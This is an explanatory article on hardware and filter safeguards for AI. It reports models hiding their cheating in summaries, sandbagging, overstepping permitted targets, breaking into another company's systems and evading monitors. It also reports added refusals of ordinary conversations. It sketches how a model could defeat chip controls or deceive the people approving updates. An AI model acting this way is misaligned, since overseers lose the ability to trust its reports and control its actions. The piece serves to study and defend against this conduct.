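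Anthropic's filter also suggests how a chip might do part of the checking itself. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds the results. This is still a statistical guess about meaning, but a very cheap one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. The probe needs

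2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

whereas even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

A small guarantee processor could probably handle that much arithmetic. But the accelerator would have to send it about 188,000 numbers for every token, and the guarantee processor would need a way to confirm that they were the model's real activations. The probe also passed 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second, larger classifier, which would need an accelerator. OpenAI trains its probes separately for each model because activations differ between models, so a rule that requires a specific probe must also require specific weights.

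*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to look inside the model by proving that, for some models, no efficient outside filter can recognise every harmful request. Its main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working together. In the standard puzzle, the solver starts with the number 2 and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two secret primes.

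With the primes 7 and 11, the divisor is 77, and ten squarings give

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

Someone who knows the primes can skip most of the squarings. The powers of 2 repeat after (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps. Ten squarings produce 2¹⁰²⁴, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long and there are millions of squarings, there is no known shortcut for someone who doesn't have the primes.

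In the proof, a harmless-looking request hides an instruction locked with such a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not, because it must use much less computation than the model. A filter on a small guarantee processor beside a powerful accelerator would have the same disadvantage. Ball and colleagues also describe a case in which no efficient filter can recognise harmful replies, even if it runs for longer than the model.

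An acknowledged limitation of these proofs is that their models may behave in contrived ways, since they have to be willing to solve the puzzles and obey what they find. The results show that no outside filter works for every possible model, but not that outside filters must fail for any particular model in use today. They also don't rule out a probe, because it reads the model's internal calculations.

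### Locking the actions instead

A company can also let an agent write anything but restrict what it can do. An agent usually needs a key or password to pay a bill, release a program or sign a contract. If an HSM holds the key, the agent has to send the module a request each time, and the module can apply conditions that it can check without interpreting meaning.

Suppose a company's AI agent pays suppliers. A hardware security module signs payments only to accounts on an approved list, up to £5,000 each and £20,000 a day in total. A larger payment or a new account needs the smartcards of two managers, who read the amount and account number on a screen attached directly to the module.

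| The agent's request | The module's response | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| £3,000 to a listed supplier | Signs | The invoice may be false, or the company may have paid it already |
| Ten such payments in one day | Signs six and refuses the rest | The company may lose £18,000 |
| £3,000 to a new account | Waits for two managers | The agent may have misled both managers |
| £40,000 to a listed supplier | Waits for two managers | The managers may approve a purchase the company doesn't need |

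If the agent goes wrong over a two-day weekend and no manager approves anything, the company can lose at most £40,000, whereas an agent that held the key could empty the account.

A payment within the spending limit can still do harm, as could the permitted commands that Bond and Anderson studied. The agent might pay a listed cloud company £4,000 for servers and use them for something nobody authorised. The payment would satisfy every condition, because the module can't check what the servers are for. A quota would be even less useful for a key that signs software updates, since a single harmful update could reach every customer.

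The managers have a similar problem because their cards, like the button on an iPhone, prove only that they agreed. The screen stops the agent from showing them one account number and submitting another, but it can't check the agent's explanation for the payment. If the agent wrongly reports that a supplier has changed banks, both managers may read the new account number correctly and still approve a payment to a thief.

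This risk is plausible. The AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, tasks with impossibly high targets to see whether it would cheat. The model often played down or omitted its cheating in its summaries for users, even though it called the same methods cheating in its private reasoning. A manager who reads only the agent's summary may therefore miss the most important fact. Phoning the supplier on a known number is safer, because the agent doesn't control the answer.

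Approvals also take time. At three minutes each, 100 a day would take each manager five hours, and they would probably stop reading carefully. The company has to set the limits high enough that only a few requests need approval, which also lets the agent spend more without it.

OpenAI already trains its models to get the user's confirmation before certain high-risk actions on a computer. That protection works only if the model asks, whereas the module won't sign without the cards. But locking a key doesn't prevent harmful text, such as an explanation of how to make a weapon, because a person carries out the instructions and the model doesn't need the key.

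### Making harm slower or smaller

Limiting a model's resources reduces the harm it can do in a given time, and the chip doesn't have to identify which actions are harmful. The circuits that Ma and Forzani simulated can make a language model take about five times as long. The benefit depends on how long the harmful task takes. OpenAI expects a model to need dozens to hundreds of exchanges to give an attacker meaningful help with a serious cyberattack. If an attack took 200 exchanges of one minute each, the slowdown would extend it from 3 hours 20 minutes to 16 hours 40 minutes, and somebody might notice in time. But a dangerous answer that normally takes ten seconds would be just as dangerous if it took 50.

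Limiting outgoing traffic could also make a model's weights harder to steal. Suppose the weights fill a terabyte and a server is allowed to send out only 5 gigabytes a day, which is enough for over a billion tokens of text. Copying the weights through that server would take 200 days. But a thief who controlled 100 such servers could do it in two, so the limit has to cover the whole data centre. Hardware suits this task because a device can measure the amount of traffic without having to interpret its content.

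Ma and Forzani's circuits can't distinguish language models by purpose, because a hospital's assistant uses the chip in much the same way as an attacker's agent. When a suspicion is wrong, slowing the chip does less damage than shutting it down. If a false alarm lasts an hour, the customer would lose 60 minutes of computing in a shutdown, 48 minutes in an 80 per cent slowdown, and 12 minutes in a 20 per cent slowdown. An operator could start with a small slowdown and increase it as the evidence grew.

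### The cost to legitimate users

Filters now need less computation. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system needs 3.5 per cent as much computation as their version of the earlier design.

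The remaining burden falls mainly on people whose honest work looks dangerous. OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and acknowledges that they also hinder some harmless users. A blocked user can retry the request on a less capable model. Security researchers can also apply for an access programme that verifies their identity and allows more cybersecurity work, though the most dangerous requests stay blocked.

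The access programme partly replaces checks on behaviour with checks on identity, which hardware can perform far more reliably. For example, a researcher could prove who they are with a key in a security chip. The check would still admit an approved researcher who turned dishonest, and it would exclude honest people who have no institution to vouch for them.

### When the model is the adversary

A model that tries to escape its limits resembles a remote intruder with an employee's permissions, rather than a thief or a dishonest owner. Ma and Forzani assume that it can run code, rewrite the programs it uses on the GPU and interact with the operating system, but can't alter the chip. They also keep the controls for their circuits out of reach of software. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although OpenAI believes its normal production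 safeguards would have prevented this.

Ordinary access controls work poorly when the attacker is an AI agent. According to Ma and Forzani, these controls rest on the assumption that an accountable person starts every program, so a program with the right permissions must be acting for that person. But an agent may act against an honest user's wishes while staying within the permissions that user gave it. Removing those permissions would make the agent safer but less useful.

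Security hardware, however, is strongest against an attacker that can't physically handle it. TEE.fail and the attack on the Xbox One required someone to work on the machine, which a model can't do alone.

A model may not always need physical access to attack a chip. In TPM-Fail, researchers extracted keys using only software and careful timing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also lists several attacks on Intel's older trusted execution environment, including Plundervolt, in which software lowers the processor's voltage until the processor makes errors. A model that is good at finding software flaws might discover other such attacks. It could also try to get malicious firmware signed, particularly if the company that signs the firmware uses the model to write or review it.

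The model might also persuade or deceive a person who has physical access to the hardware. It could tell a technician that a working safety device is faulty and needs replacing, or mislead the people who approve updates about what a new version does. Requiring several approvals helps if the approvers investigate separately. If each of three approvers has a 10 per cent chance of being fooled, and they judge independently, the chance of fooling all three is 0.1 per cent. If all three rely on a single report written by the model, the chance may be close to 10 per cent.

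Somebody also has to notice that the model is misbehaving. The AI Security Institute found that monitors that saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could also read its reasoning. A device that examines only payment requests or network traffic may have the same weakness. But reading the reasoning may become less useful too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to incriminate itself there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. OpenAI observed this mostly in tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so it is evidence of ability more than of inclination.

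### A necessary layer or the wrong target?

Ma and Forzani consider hardware a necessary layer. Training and filters are meant to control what a model says but leave its abilities intact, and a capable model may get around them. Filters and permissions are also software, which a model with enough access might change. A limit in the chip would hold even if the model had deceived its trainers and taken over the operating system.

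Ball and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion, arguing that safe behaviour has to come from the model's own judgement because a separate and weaker judge can't reliably supervise it. On this view, an outside filter would be unreliable even if a chip protected it perfectly. OpenAI takes a milder position, calling alignment (training a model to act as people intend) its "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. Gomes argues that no single layer is enough. For large-scale misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, he would use software to filter replies and hardware only to limit computation for work that hasn't passed attestation.

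In one test, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If the result is right, better training removed the problem in this test without any new hardware, but it can't guarantee how Astra will behave in situations the test didn't cover. A network device that allowed connections only to a fixed list of addresses could guarantee that no model, however badly trained, reached any other address, as long as the device worked and all traffic passed through it. Nobody can write such a list for dangerous sentences, so hardware can at best prove that a filter for them ran, and the protection is only as good as the filter and the model's own training.
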